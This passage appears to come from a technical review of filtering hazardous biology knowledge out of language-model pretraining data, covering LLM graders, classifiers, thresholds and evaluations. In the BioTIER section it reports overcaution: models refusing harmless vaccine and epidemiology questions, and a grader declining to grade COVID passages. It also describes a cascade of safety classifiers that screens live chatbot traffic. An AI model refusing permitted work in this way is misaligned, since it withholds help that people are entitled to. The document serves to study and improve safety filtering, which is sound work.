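The way a rubric combines its criteria also matters. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced a widely copied rubric that grades web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It is additive, so a page earns one point for some basic educational information, another for covering educational topics more directly, and so on. This format worked best of the several the researchers tried. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses the same prompt, adding only the page's language. An additive scale may suit hazards less well, because a bare list of dangerous steps could earn the points for detail but miss those for background and explanation. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) graded web text for harm and instead told the grader to give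 the highest score that applied.

Their rubric also shows how much a general safety scale can differ from a hazard definition. It runs from 0, for text suitable for children, to 5, for hate speech, threats and instructions for harmful acts. Mild profanity scores 1, and detailed medical advice that could lead to harm scores 4. The rubric mentions weapons of mass destruction only in a list of sample reasons for a score. A virology methods paper in neutral language could easily score 0.

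The output format can affect the result. Maini and colleagues asked for answers in JSON, a structured data format, and small Llama models got the format wrong about a quarter of the time. The team fixed this by supplying the start of each answer, but this kept the models from reasoning at length before answering. A language model generates text in order, so a reason given after the score can't have influenced the score.

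### Grading a sample and imitating the grader

Running a large grader over a whole corpus takes too much computation, so the usual solution is to have it grade a sample and then train a small classifier to reproduce its grades. *The FineWeb Datasets* used Llama 3 70B to grade 460,000 web pages, then trained a classifier on 410,000 of the grades and tested it on the other 50,000. The classifier had an F1 of 0.82 at separating pages that scored 3 or more from the rest. Running it on 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Llama 3 70B has more than 600 times as many weights, so it would probably have needed millions of hours. Models trained on the selected pages, called FineWeb-Edu, scored 37% on the broad exam MMLU, compared with 33% for models trained on the unfiltered pages.

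Developers still use this method. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to grade 500,000 German pages, after finding that two smaller graders performed worse on average.

The F1 of 0.82 measures agreement with the grader, and the grader may disagree with people. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of agreement. The team wanted to remove toxic web pages but keep neutral discussion of the same subjects, so they sorted pages into "safe", "topical" and "toxic". Two experts independently labelled 491 pages, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 (like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement). Using the team's prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified toxic pages with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. GPT-4o then graded 3 million pages, and the team used about 253,000 of them to train a classifier with 149 million weights. Measured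 against GPT-4o's labels, the classifier had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81.

The errors of the two steps can add up. If the grader finds 79% of toxic pages and the classifier finds a random 81% of those, the classifier finds

0.79 × 0.81 ≈ 64%

of toxic pages, plus any that it flags although the grader missed them. On a separate collection of labelled sentences from OpenAI, the grader's F1 was 0.80 and the classifier's was 0.73. The classifier's mistakes also followed a pattern. Most of the pages it wrongly flagged only reported an act of hate or violence, and these had confused the grader too.

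This rubric separates topical from toxic text largely by intent, so it is a poor model for a filter meant to remove hazardous knowledge. It classes ethical hacking tutorials as topical, and a filter based on it would keep them even though they may teach the same techniques as a criminal's guide.

Maini and colleagues compared classifiers trained on a grader's scores with other language models given the same rubric. The reference scores came from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The paper reports 10,000 labelled training examples in one place and a mixture of 39,000 in another.

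| Tool | F1, averaged over the six scores | Recall of texts scored 1 or more | Recall of texts scored 3 or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier, 137 million weights | 0.41 | 77% | 68% |
| Classifier, 434 million weights | 0.45 | 89% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the rubric | 0.33 | 90% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with the rubric | 0.35 | 89% | 52% |
| Higher score of Qwen and the smaller classifier | 0.36 | 95% | 75% |

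The classifiers reproduced GPT-4o-mini's exact scores better than language models many times their size. The classifiers had been trained on examples of its scoring, while Llama and Qwen were given only the rubric's text. Llama's high recall came partly from scoring too much text as harmful. The Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers scored 0. One gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and exposure to radiation.

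A classifier that imitates a grader may favour a particular writing style, as the rebuilt GPT-3 quality filter did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while keeping their information. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the rewritten pages passed an educational filter that had rejected the originals.

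### Six scorers compared

Chen and colleagues compared a model grader directly with their other tools for finding text about weapons. They tested five of their six scorers on synthetic documents:

| Scorer | How it scores a document | F1 |
|---|---|---:|
| Prompted grader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies a written constitution | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labelled examples | 0.94 |
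| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | Compares a general model's predictions with those of a version trained on harmful documents | Below 0.94 |
| Holdout loss, prompted | The same, but the second model has harmful documents in its prompt | Below 0.94 |
| FastText | Learned weights for pairs of words | Below 0.94 |
| Name list | Density of names connected with these weapons | Not tested |

The grader's lead was small, and it was judging test documents written by the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the grader was costly, the team used it only as a second check on documents that the classifier had flagged.

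With that check, the filtered model did slightly better on weapons questions than the unfiltered one, whereas filtering with the classifier alone reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. To explain this, Chen and colleagues suggested that either the test documents were unlike real web pages, or the definition was too subtle for a simple prompt and easier to learn from labelled examples.

Experts could test these explanations by labelling four sets of documents, covering clear and near-boundary cases in both synthetic and real text. If the problem is that real pages look different from synthetic ones, the grader should do well on both synthetic sets and badly on both real ones. If the definition is too subtle, it should do badly on near-boundary documents, whether synthetic or real. The developer could then add detailed decision rules and labelled examples to the prompt. A large improvement on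 near-boundary documents would suggest that the original prompt had left out too much. Mendu and colleagues found that examples and step-by-step reasoning improved their grader, though on a different kind of harm.

The grader might also have followed the definition correctly. The weapons questions came from WMDP, which tests proxy knowledge, so a grader that kept pages on less dangerous science could leave the score unchanged. However, the harmful test documents were answers to WMDP questions, and the grader's high F1 means that it flagged most of them. This explanation therefore holds only if the grader treated similar material differently on real pages.

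Chance may explain the slight increase. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above random guessing, so a gain of half a point would look like a 6% improvement on the relative scale that Chen and colleagues used. They also replaced the removed documents to keep the datasets the same size, which could have slightly raised the share of hazardous text if the grader confirmed mostly harmless documents for removal. They could help settle the question by publishing the number of documents each filter removed and expert labels for a sample of those on which the classifier and the grader disagreed.

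### What else can change a grader's verdict

In the bread example, changing a clause changed the meaning of the rubric. Verdicts also move when the meaning stays the same. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 models 880 items to judge, each with two differently worded versions of the same instruction. They also repeated each version unchanged, because a grader sometimes contradicts itself on an identical prompt. They then calculated

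cost of rewording = agreement when repeating the same prompt − agreement between the two wordings

The average loss was 5.7 percentage points when graders judged whether a statement was true, and 18.1 points when they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. For Llama 3.3 70B, which O'Brien and colleagues used to label web pages, the losses were 4.8 and 22 points. The five-point scale accounted for much of the difference. Merging the five ratings into "high" and "low" reduced the average loss for coherence to 7.4 points.

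Asking a grader the same question repeatedly and taking the majority verdict doesn't stop the result from depending on the prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two equivalent prompts 20 times each on ten questions, and for several questions the majority verdict changed with the prompt.

The layout of a rubric also affects verdicts, particularly for hazard rubrics with many exceptions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) moved the exceptions in a safety policy from individual clauses to a section at the front, without changing their content. This reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the graders' ordinary inconsistency. A developer who rearranges a rubric halfway through labelling may therefore produce two sets of labels that follow slightly different boundaries.

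Some graders favour a score because of its place in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the options in five-point rubrics so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased grader would have chosen each position 20% of the time. On one set of summaries, Google's Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31% of the time and the first 12%, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. If a rubric lists hazard scores from low to high, a model that favours the last option will probably flag too much. When a prompt covered several criteria at once, their order also affected scores.

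*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) examines whether it matters which end of the scale is the good one. The rubric by Maini and colleagues could be confusing because it asks for a "safety score" but gives the highest number to the least safe text.

Xu and colleagues also cite evidence that graders tend to give longer answers higher scores. Long web pages can instead score too low, because developers often truncate them before grading. The German project graded only the first 4,096 tokens of each page, so a hazardous passage after that point could not affect the score. Mendu and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 0.83 with inputs of up to 512 tokens and 0.85 with inputs of up to 1,024.

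The choice of model often matters more than any of these details. When Mendu and colleagues gave their prompt to other models, its F1 for toxic pages fell from 0.83 to 0.64 with Gemini 2 Flash, 0.35 with Gemma 2 27B and 0.06 with a version of DeepSeek's R1. The R1 version found only 3% of toxic pages. Part of the drop may be because the team had refined the prompt for GPT-4o, but a developer still can't assume that a prompt will work with a different grader.

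A commercial model can even change while keeping its name. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested whether 52 models refused dangerous biology requests and answered harmless ones, then retested four of the models within weeks. The share of dangerous requests refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These figures measure how models respond to requests, and their grades might be more stable. But a developer who labels documents over several months should regrade a fixed set of them from time to time, or use an open-weight model that no one else can alter.

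### Refusals and expert knowledge

A grader may also refuse to grade. In one of Bellibatlu and colleagues' tasks, models had to choose which of two passages about COVID-19 better answered a query. A Claude Sonnet model declined about 25% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 about 5%, while the other models did not refuse. These passages came from a collection built for testing search engines, so a grader might refuse more often when grading text about weapons.

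If a grader model refuses to grade hazardous documents more often than others, leaving out the ungraded documents removes some of the most useful training examples. Labeling them harmless teaches the classifier to keep similar text, while labeling them hazardous may teach it to remove ordinary research on infectious disease. The safest option is to send them to a grader without refusal training or to a human expert.

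A grader may also lack the expertise to recognise a hazard. Marshall and colleagues, at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, had 15 specialists with PhDs write the 542 requests in their test. Most of the 52 models answered every request in one group that the specialists had placed in the highest-risk category. That group also made up more than 40% of the dangerous requests answered by each of the four most cautious models. A model might recognise a danger and answer anyway, so this isn't a direct test of grading. But a gap shared by so many models suggests that a grader asked to flag "dangerous biology" could miss a whole subject. A rubric can avoid this by naming the subject, provided an expert has thought of it.

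### Making grades more reliable

One remedy is to have several models vote. Marshall and colleagues used small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to decide whether each answer contained the information requested, and all three agreed about 96% of the time. The narrow question probably helped, since the models didn't have to judge how dangerous the information was.

If each of three graders is wrong on 10% of documents, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on

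3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If several graders each misjudge 10% of pages and all make the same mistakes, a majority vote is still wrong on 10%. Models from one company are likely to share faults, and those from different companies may have the same gaps in biology. A majority vote also treats false alarms and missed hazards alike. Maini and colleagues wanted to miss as little harmful text as possible, so they took the higher of two scores. This raised recall but flagged more harmless pages.

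Another remedy is to replace the scale with separate yes/no questions. For a hazard filter, the grader might judge whether the text describes a procedure, whether the procedure is on an agreed list, and whether a trained laboratory worker could attempt it from the description. A program then flags the document if all three answers are yes. Experts can check each answer separately, and a developer who later decides to flag less detailed texts can recombine the existing answers without grading everything again.

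Errors still build up across questions. If the grader correctly answers yes to each question for 95% of hazardous documents, and the errors are independent, the program flags only about 86% of those documents. Position bias also persists with fewer options. For five of the six graders that Xu and colleagues tested, the bias was weakest with three or five options and strongest with two or nine. Shuffling the options and averaging the results helped the more biased graders, and three orderings gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten.

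Neither remedy shows whether the grader agrees with experts, so a developer needs some expert labels to compare it with. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used 100 texts to choose a grader, a prompt and the prompt's language before labelling a larger set. People had graded only half of these texts. The rest were translations that kept the scores an English classifier had given the originals, so the comparison partly measured agreement with another model.

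Comparing a model's grades with people's can reveal a consistent bias. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students grade each of 100 pages with the FineWeb-Edu rubric. On average, the students scored the pages 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B did, a large gap when the usual cut-off is 3 out of 5. The researchers had chosen pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. A developer can correct a uniform gap by moving the cut-off. If the grader overrates only certain pages, such as those that read like an encyclopedia, the developer has to change the rubric or the grader.

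In Bellibatlu and colleagues' test, only six of the 25 models matched the expert's exact coherence score more than 40% of the time. Exact agreement isn't necessary for a filter, though, because filtering depends only on which side of the cut-off a document falls. Expert time is therefore best spent on documents near the cut-off, plus enough clearly hazardous ones to measure recall.

A small expert-labeled sample gives an imprecise estimate of a grader's recall. Mendu and colleagues' expert set had 21 toxic pages about illegal activities, so the grader's recall of 77% on them has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. To measure a recall of 90% to within 3 points, a developer would need experts to identify about 385 hazardous documents, none of which the developer had used to write or refine the prompt.

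## Combining stages and setting the threshold

Running a large model on a whole corpus costs too much, and a keyword list flags too much harmless text, so developers often run tools in sequence. A fast one clears most documents, and a slower one examines the rest. The result depends on how the tools' errors overlap and on the score at which the last tool removes a document.

### How errors combine

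Suppose a corpus of one million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones. A keyword list flags 98% of the hazardous documents and 8% of the harmless ones. A classifier run on the same corpus would flag 90% and 5%. If their errors are independent, the developer has these options:

| Remove a document if | Hazardous removed | Harmless removed | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The list flags it | 980 | 79,920 | 1.2% |
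| The classifier flags it | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Both flag it | 882 | 3,996 | 18% |
| Either flags it | 998 | 125,874 | 0.8% |

Requiring both flags multiplies the recalls, 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.88, so the pair misses more hazardous text than either tool alone. It also multiplies the false-alarm rates, 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, which is why precision rises sharply. Parallel flagging, where one flag is enough, multiplies the miss rates. It misses only two hazardous documents but removes about 30 times as much harmless text as requiring both flags does.

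Whether the two tools' errors are independent hardly affects recall here. Two tools with recalls of 98% and 90% will both flag between 88% and 90% of hazardous documents. Independence matters far more for precision, because both tools tend to flag harmless text that is close to the boundary. If every harmless document that the classifier flags also contains the listed terms, the sequence removes 49,950 harmless documents and its precision is only 1.7%. A developer should therefore measure the classifier's errors on documents that the list has already flagged.

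A later stage can only return text to the corpus. It can't recover a hazardous document that the list missed, and if it clears the wrong documents it undoes the list's work, which may be what happened when Chen and colleagues added a grader. The early stage therefore needs high recall, while its precision mainly affects cost:

cost per document = cost of early stage + share passed on × cost of later stage

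Systems that screen live conversations use the same design, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces to work from 2001 on detecting objects in images. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version at Anthropic in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% to a larger one that uses three times as much compute. Together they use about 43% (1/3 + 0.1) of the compute that the larger classifier would use alone. A later version, which starts with a probe on the chatbot's activations, flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

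### Lists with and without a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with several combinations of their keyword list and classifier. They call filters "strong" or "weak" according to how much text they remove, not how well they work. The "strong" filter uses the list alone throughout training. The "weak" filter uses the list alone in the main stage and adds the classifier only in the final stage. Elsewhere in the paper, "weak" means any filter that applies the classifier after the list, including one that does so in both stages.

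The list alone removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. Adding the classifier at a threshold of 0.0105 reduced the final-stage share to 4.96%. With the threshold at 0.5, the list and classifier together removed 0.94% in the main stage and 2.02% in the final stage.

The team tested proxy knowledge with the reduced set of WMDP multiple-choice questions and with a completion test, in which the model rates each possible answer without being shown the others. Here "both" means the list followed by the classifier at 0.0105:

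| Main stage | Final stage | Multiple choice | Completion | Proxy average | General average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| List | Both | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Both | Both | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Both | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% | 56.2% |

All four filters lowered the proxy average by roughly 9 or 10 percentage points. In the final stage, the list alone removed nearly twice as much as the list with the classifier, but lowered the average by only half a point more. The model therefore seems to have learned little of what WMDP tests from the documents that the classifier cleared. For the "weak" model, the team replaced the removed documents with documents the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of scientific text similar.

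The "weak" model's general score is 1.8 points higher than the unfiltered model's, but almost all of that difference comes from a single test of predicting the last word of a passage. On MMLU, a broad exam, the two models scored 44.8% and 44.9%. With only one model for each combination, differences of a point or two could easily be chance.

The comparison doesn't include a model filtered at 0.5, although the team trained and released one. Its scores would help show how far a developer can relax the threshold before the unwanted knowledge returns.

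The difference in computation gives little reason to prefer one combination over another. Using the classifier only in the final stage lowered the added computation from 0.83% to 0.61% of that used for training. In both cases, most of the added computation went into building the classifier, and that amount would not rise if the developer used the same filter for a larger model.

### What a score means after an earlier stage

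A classifier's score reflects the mix of documents in its training set, and the earlier stage changes the mix it meets in use. Let s be the score, π the hazardous share of the training set, and p the hazardous share of the documents that the classifier reviews. If the scores were accurate probabilities for the training mix, and only the mix has changed, then

odds that the document is hazardous = [s / (1 − s)] × [p / (1 − p)] / [π / (1 − π)]

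For O'Brien and colleagues' classifier, π was 34%. Nobody knows p, but it would be about 1.2% if 0.1% of the corpus were hazardous and the list caught all of it. The scores would then mean the following:

| Score | Chance that the document is hazardous |
|---:|---:|
| 0.0105 | 0.025% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 17% |
| 0.98 | 54% |

A document would need a score of about 0.98 before it was more likely to be hazardous than harmless.

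The assumption that only the mix has changed is a strong one. Only 11% of the web-page seeds carried the hazardous label, so the classifier may already give web pages lower scores. If the calculation starts from 11% instead of 34%, a web page that scores 0.5 has about a 9% chance of being hazardous, so most such pages would still be harmless.

Changing the keyword list changes p, and therefore what every score means, even if the classifier stays the same. The training stage matters too. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed 11% of the flagged documents in the main stage and 22% in the final stage, which was richer in scientific text. If the final stage's higher rate reflects a higher share of hazardous text, using one threshold for both stages applies two different standards.

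### The threshold as a second definition

Choosing a threshold also means deciding how much harmless text to give up to remove one hazardous document. If a document has a chance c of being hazardous, deleting many like it removes (1 − c) / c harmless documents for each hazardous one. With p at 1.2%, that is about 42 harmless documents at a score of 0.5 and about 4,000 at 0.0105. The published hazard definitions don't state an acceptable ratio, so whoever sets the threshold adds a rule to the written definition.

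The threshold can matter as much as the wording of the definition. In the final training stage, O'Brien and colleagues' list and classifier would remove about 1.8 million documents at a threshold of 0.5 and 4.4 million at 0.0105. The definition, seeds and trained classifier are the same in both cases. The team say they chose 0.0105, which filtered about 5% of that stage's documents, and limited tuning to avoid overfitting. A reader who knew only the six WMDP topics they targeted could not tell which of the two thresholds they had used.

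Chen and colleagues looked more directly at what a threshold does to a model. They trained models on data filtered at different thresholds and plotted weapons knowledge against each useful ability. At their chosen threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

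of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. None of the tests of useful abilities showed a significant drop, although the mathematics results were noisy and rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

Two-thirds of the advantage remained, and a different threshold would have given a different figure. Chen and colleagues don't explain why they chose 0.939. If a developer picks the threshold that scores best and reports its score on the same questions, the result will tend to overstate how well the filter works, because part of that score may be luck. Keeping some questions back for a final test would avoid this. Comparing thresholds also takes a lot of compute, since each one requires training another model.

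A developer can instead set a target before looking at the results. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) did this for a different task, removing training questions that resemble test questions. The researchers required any threshold on similarity of meaning to reach at least 90% precision. Their cautious estimates of precision ranged from 5% to 21%, so they selected no such threshold. At the loosest setting, reviewers confirmed that 52 of 59 sampled removals were mistakes. A developer may reasonably accept low precision in a hazard filter, but a written target set in advance would at least record what share of mistaken removals they will accept.

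### How much labelling errors matter

Moving a threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The experiment in which Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random shows what happens when both become more common. Even before any flips, their token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. If its accuracy is a and a share r of its labels flip, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

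Flipping 5% of labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%, rather than 16%, because a few flips correct existing mistakes. The slowdown on medical text is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to do as well. In models with up to 521 million weights, this slowdown fell steeply with the first added errors and then levelled off. One likely reason is that a good filter leaves so little medical text that a few extra misses multiply the amount. A filter that misses 6% of medical tokens instead of 1% gives the model six times as many to learn from.

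Rathi and Radford propose compensating for a poor classifier with a very low threshold and a larger model. The low threshold removes nearly all the medical text and much of the harmless text, but a large model can learn general skills from what is left. Their experiments partly support this. As models grew, heavier filtering gave a better combination of poor medical and good general performance, but at any given size it also made the models worse at everything else.

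Rathi and Radford acknowledge a weakness in this argument. If larger models need fewer examples to learn harmless subjects, they may also need fewer to learn hazardous ones, and the few hazardous documents that the filter misses could eventually be enough to teach them. In their experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights. A developer short of good text may also be unable to spare the harmless documents that the filter removes.

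Labeling errors can do more damage if the developer uses the labels for more than deletion. Glarou and Jaggi combine document filtering with suppression, which is extra training that pushes the model away from predicting medical text. In their smallest model, the combination preserved general ability better than suppression alone. But if the classifier misses a medical document, the model can learn from it, and the document can also be missing from the suppression data. If the classifier flags a harmless document by mistake, the error may harm the model twice, when the developer deletes the document and also trains the model against it.

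### Confining knowledge to removable weights

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the harm from missed labels by keeping the hazardous text in training. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text that the classifier confidently assigns to the subject changes only the reserved weights. Text confidently judged harmless trains the rest of the network with the reserved weights switched off. All other text, including any hazardous text that the labels missed, trains the whole network as usual. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

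This method tolerates labelling errors because, once the labelled text has concentrated knowledge of the subject in the reserved weights, unlabelled text on the subject mainly changes those weights too. The team confirmed this by measuring how strongly different texts would change each part of a trained network.

The first experiment was to remove Spanish from models trained on short stories in English and Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a data filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. This leakage also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

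The second experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and articles on other subjects could still contain some biology. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with two filters by calculating how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to match each result:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
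|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Delete biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Delete biology and related articles | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Reserve weights for biology | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures mean that the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one, because they trained on more general articles in place of the deleted ones. Reserving weights removed the most biology. It damaged related subjects less than the wider filter did but far more than the narrow filter did, and it was the only method that made the model worse at general subjects. In further tests on the Spanish task, reserving weights removed Spanish better than filtering did when the labels had missed some of the Spanish text, but no better when the labels had found all of it.

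Reserving weights also makes a single threshold matter less, because a developer can leave doubtful documents unlabelled. Confident mistakes are still a problem. If the classifier is sure that dangerous instructions in plain language are harmless, they may end up in the harmless set, which trains only the weights that the developer will keep. In the Wikipedia experiment, the harmless set held only 10% of the articles not labelled as biology, and a set that small would be easier to check.

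*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Text that is labelled hazardous updates only designated experts, and general text never passes through them. The developer can then remove those experts. The method can move knowledge that a model has already learned, so a developer could apply it after pretraining.

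Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. Their models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful scores, so they measured only how well the models predicted text. Biology also made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia tokens, probably far more than the share of truly hazardous text in a web corpus. With much less labelled text, the subject might not concentrate in the reserved weights strongly enough for them to absorb hazardous text that the labels missed.

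## Why filters learn the subject and not the danger

A text's subject is usually clear from its words. It is harder to tell how much the text would help someone cause harm, because that depends on how specific and complete it is and on who reads it. For example, a bread recipe with the quantities and oven temperature removed keeps nearly all of its words, but a beginner can no longer follow it.

A classifier trained to separate hazardous seed examples from harmless ones will rely mostly on subject unless its builders choose the examples to prevent this. If subject alone sorts 95% of the examples correctly, most of the training signal for finer distinctions comes from the other 5%.

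Suppose a filter recognises its subject perfectly and removes every document on it and nothing else. Then

precision = share of documents on the subject that are dangerous

recall = share of dangerous documents that are on the subject

In a hypothetical corpus, 20,000 documents are about infectious disease and 1,000 are dangerous, including 800 of those about infectious disease. A filter that flags exactly the infectious disease documents has 4% precision and 80% recall. A larger classifier or cleaner topic labels can't improve either figure, because the filter already identifies the subject perfectly.

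### Twelve documents that a filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues published twelve of the documents that their keyword list and classifier removed from the final training stage. They picked two at random from each of six sources:

| Source | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease | Study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients |
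| Web pages | Report on lung transplant rejection in mice | News report on oil prices and the Omicron variant |
| Wikipedia | A 2020 college basketball tournament | Antibiotics used in combination |
| StackExchange, a question-and-answer site | How to interpret a type of genetic data | How to protect software code from copying |
| Instruction tasks | English sentences to translate into French | Summary of an article about deadly viruses |
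| Science questions and answers | Proteins and the progress of prostate cancer | Making amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria |

None of the twelve explains how to harm anyone, but they are too few to give a good estimate of the filter's precision. Even if 22% of the documents it removed were hazardous, twelve drawn at random would all be harmless about one time in 20. The sample also weights each source equally, while the great majority of removed documents were scientific papers and web pages.

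The filter misclassified even the subject of some of these pages. The basketball page mentions COVID-19 because the pandemic stopped the tournament after one day, and the oil report mentions the virus because traders feared it would reduce demand. O'Brien and colleagues identify non-technical writing about the pandemic as a common source of false positives, and they think most of the StackExchange removals were mistakes. The low threshold of 0.0105 contributes to these errors, and a higher threshold or a better topic classifier could probably prevent many of them.

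The medical documents are a harder problem. The team counts Wikipedia pages on drugs and antimicrobial resistance as likely to contain proxy knowledge, and considers most of the science questions it looked at related to the target topics. That may be reasonable if the aim is to lower a WMDP score. But a hazard definition about weapons would not cover an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics, and a classifier that got better at recognising those topics would still remove it.

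O'Brien and colleagues write that "our filters likely have high false-positive rates" and expect that others can design more precise ones. They are more confident about recall, because the filtered models' WMDP scores fell to near chance. However, WMDP covers the same topics as the filter, so a low score is weak evidence of whether the filter catches dangerous text on other subjects.

### Dangerous text in ordinary words

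Someone planning an attack needs more than biology. They may also need equipment, premises and a way around legal controls, and text about these may contain no specialised biological terms. BioTIER, the test of refusals from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, includes such subjects. Marshall and colleagues divide its 542 prompts into three sets:

| Set | Prompts | Who should get answers |
|---|---:|---|
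| Narrow topics with the highest risk | 249 | Nobody, apart from vetted people testing the safeguards |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Verified scientists |
| Harmless biology, including text near the boundary | 144 | Everyone |

Four of the 17 themes in the highest-risk set, which contain 67 of its prompts (27%), are mainly about regulations, equipment, facilities or locations. A keyword list drawn from virology papers could easily miss a document on any of them, and then a classifier that runs after the list would never score it. Nobody knows what share of the dangerous text in a real corpus is about these topics.

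Marshall and colleagues tried to make keywords a poor guide to the right response by varying the prompts' tone, length and framing, and by leaving the kind of organism vague in some. They then gave every prompt to 52 models ten times. Of the 398 prompts in the two riskier sets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most (96.4%) and DeepSeek-V3.1 the fewest (5.6%). Only ten of these prompts drew a refusal from every model in at least seven of the ten attempts.

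Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious model, also wrongly refused the most harmless prompts. It answered 76.3% of them, while most models answered more than 98%. Its wrongful refusals clustered in themes close to the boundary, such as vaccines, epidemiology and the history of weapons programmes. The model refused about 34 harmless prompts on an average run. If all of them fell in the ten themes of this kind, which contain 60 prompts in total, it refused more than half of the harmless prompts near the boundary. Anthropic's models were also more likely than other companies' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Both results suggest the models were responding partly to the subject and not only to the danger.

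In the high-risk theme that most models missed completely, even the four most cautious models answered up to 83% of the prompts when they should have refused. SecureBio has withheld the theme's name for safety, so outsiders can't tell whether the models missed it because the prompts used ordinary vocabulary.

BioTIER tests whether models refuse short requests, while a data filter has to sort long documents. Some refusals may also come from a separate safety filter that blocks an answer the model would have given. BioTIER's percentages therefore don't show how well a data filter would work. A developer can still use its themes to check whether the decision rules and seed documents cover the whole definition, and its harmless prompts near the boundary to see what kinds of text a filter should keep.

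Marshall and colleagues recommend removing only the highest-risk material from pretraining data. A filter that followed this advice would have to distinguish that material from dual-use research that verified scientists may use. Both include work on engineering viruses, so the filter could not separate them by subject alone.

### Knowledge and capability

Even a filter that found all the hazardous knowledge in a corpus could leave text that helps a model develop a dangerous capability. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier to find tokens that contain medical knowledge, but their goal was to remove tokens that make a model better at medicine. Some medical text may add little to that ability, and some text on other subjects may add a lot. A statistics textbook, for example, might help a model interpret a drug trial.

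Rathi and Radford think that knowledge is generally a good proxy for capability at large scale, because removing it made their models much worse at medicine. Their choice of tests favours this conclusion, because predicting medical articles, passing medical exams and answering health questions all depend heavily on medical knowledge. Planning a long project or breaking into a network also takes general skills, such as fixing mistakes and adapting a method, which a model can learn from harmless text.

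A model might also infer what the filter removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research in which language models inferred general knowledge from separate pieces of information in their training data. It leaves open whether unsafe capabilities could emerge in practice from text that passed a filter.

Knowledge may also fail to produce uplift. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work relevant to virology. Those with help from mid-2025 language models did not do significantly better overall, but they showed signs of improvement on individual steps. Many people in both groups failed to complete the whole task, so the trial could have missed a real effect.

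### Selecting text by its influence on the model

A developer could estimate what the model learned from a text instead of judging the text by its words. Rathi and Radford suggest this as future work, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly suggests tracing risky capabilities back to particular training examples. In principle, a filter using these estimates could find a harmless-looking document that contributes to a dangerous ability and keep a virology paper that doesn't.

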